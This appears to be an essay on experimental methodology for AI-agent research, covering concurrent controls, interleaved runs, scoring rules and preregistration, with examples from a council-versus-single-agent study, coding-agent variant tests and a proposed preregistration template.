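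The logs allow one check without a concurrent control. At the start of a run the notebook is empty, so Thursday's teams should repeat about as much work as Monday's did. If they already repeat less, sharing cannot be the reason. If they repeat about as much, that is some evidence against a service change but does not rule one out, because some changes affect only agents with long histories.

### A council against a single agent

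*LLM-IDEA* also shows a separation that neither interleaving nor a registered outcome could have prevented. It compared the council with a single agent over eight runs each, with the same model, tools and 20-minute limit. The score was the number of steps a run completed before its first miss. Every council run scored 3 and every single-agent run scored 1, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.004, the lowest possible with eight pairs.

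The whole difference came from the second step, the exponent of the correction. A proposal passed if its exponent was within 0.3 of the true value, 3.5. The council's exponents were close to 3.4 and the single agent's close to 3.0. The single agent also completed the third step in every run, but got no credit for it because it had missed the second.

The data used for scoring could not support such a sharp distinction between the arms. Over the range of the orbits, the single agent's exponent fitted slightly better than the council's. *LLM-IDEA* then rescored the stored proposals, without new runs, using a rule that fits each proposal's exponent to the data before scoring it. Both arms passed, so the original scoring rule had caused the separation, not the timing of the runs.

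A smaller difference remained. The council's final exponent missed the true value by 0.15 on average, and the single agent's by 0.50 (one-sided p = 0.008). *LLM-IDEA* registered a confirmatory test of this difference on runs with a limit of 40 model calls per arm. The limit made the comparison fairer, since in the 20-minute runs the council had made 92 to 169 calls and the single agent only 10 to 14. Four pairs favoured the council and four were ties (one-sided p = 0.0625), so the claim failed under the registered rule. Four untied pairs cannot give a lower p-value, so the test was too small to settle the question.

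The runs also suggest that the results depended on how often the fitting tool's feedback reached the council. With almost no feedback, none of eight final exponents was close enough to the true value. Four were close enough with about one delivery per run, and seven were with many deliveries. This resembles a dose-response pattern, but the runs with more feedback also had more model calls, and *LLM-IDEA* treats the comparison as descriptive. A test of this mechanism would fix the number of calls and randomly assign the amount of feedback.

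### Three leads on new tasks

Preregistration is more effective against selection effects, as Nguyen's tests of three modified coding agents show. Each agent had the most successes among several variants on 48 tasks, with two runs per task, and was then tested once on new tasks under a rule fixed in advance.

| What Nguyen changed | Variants | Lead in the first test | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p-value |
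|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | 6.2 points | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| How the agent edits files | 2 | 1.0 points | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| An added sub-agent step | 2 | 5.2 points | +4.10 points | 0.04 |

None of the three passed, though the third failed only on its p-value. The unchanged agent always shared their job queue, so selection is a more likely explanation than timing for why the leads disappeared. Nguyen calculates that if no variant were better than the unchanged agent, the best of five would still lead by 2.4 points on average and the best of two by 1.2. Leads at least as large as the three observed would then have probabilities of 9%, 59% and 10%.

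The third agent's results show why the test also has to be chosen in advance. The agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs on the new tasks, compared with 97 for the unchanged agent. For judging whether the same two agents would differ again on the same tasks, this gap is 2.9 standard deviations, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence. But Nguyen's rule concerned whether the gain would carry over to other software projects. The registered test therefore used the 19 projects as its units, and most of the net gain came from three of them. A researcher free to choose the test afterwards could have reported a clear improvement.

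### What the proposals require

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for such records. Researchers would state the exact model version, the date of access, the settings, the limits on time and retries, and the full text of every prompt. They would also fix the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding responses, and disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried.

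Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The effect ranged from negative to stronger than is typical in humans, depending on the model, prompt, question and other choices. A researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to keep trying versions until one works. This is convincing about selection, but low costs also let researchers explore first and register only the version that worked. On the template, researchers disclose pilot tests and confirm that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro accepts that they can still lie.

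A stricter protocol commits researchers to run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after the registration, so they can't tune their prompts on that model before registering. This doesn't make the arms concurrent. If the power-grid group ran only the notebook arm on the new model and reused its stored control, it would confound the effect of the notebook with that of the model change. Both arms have to run on the new model, in shared batches.

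Vaccaro's proposal comes closest to covering the timing of runs. Vaccaro asks for the access date because providers can change a model without renaming it, and lists request timing and batch size among the choices that researchers could exploit. But an access date does not show whether the control ran in the morning and the treatment in the evening. Vaccaro does not call for a particular order of arms or for a mechanism, and the protocol for future models covers only the choice of model.

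Large multi-agent experiments can already be preregistered. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 1,584 simulations. Registration does not prevent interruptions, however. Qian had to replace the host computer partway through, and about three runs took place on both machines. Qian kept the new machine's results and disclosed the overlap. Qian's description of the design gives the number of runs and the models but not the order of the arms. Nguyen's experiment with prompt discrepancies shows that a registered design can include the order.

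### Registration with interleaved runs

Registration and interleaving prevent different errors. Suppose the notebook has no effect. If the group interleaves its runs but later picks the best of ten independent measures, it will report a false effect in 40% of experiments. If it registers one measure but runs the arms on different days, the rate is about 16% with 50 runs per arm and the seven-point session effects assumed earlier. If it registers one measure and interleaves its runs, the rate is the intended 5%.

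Registering a mechanism is useful even when the runs are interleaved. Comparison with a plain control can show that the notebook raised the success rate, but not whether the agents benefited from sharing or only from extra model calls. Adding the private-notebook arm to the same batches can separate the two explanations, and registering the prediction beforehand keeps the group from inventing an explanation to fit whichever arm does better.
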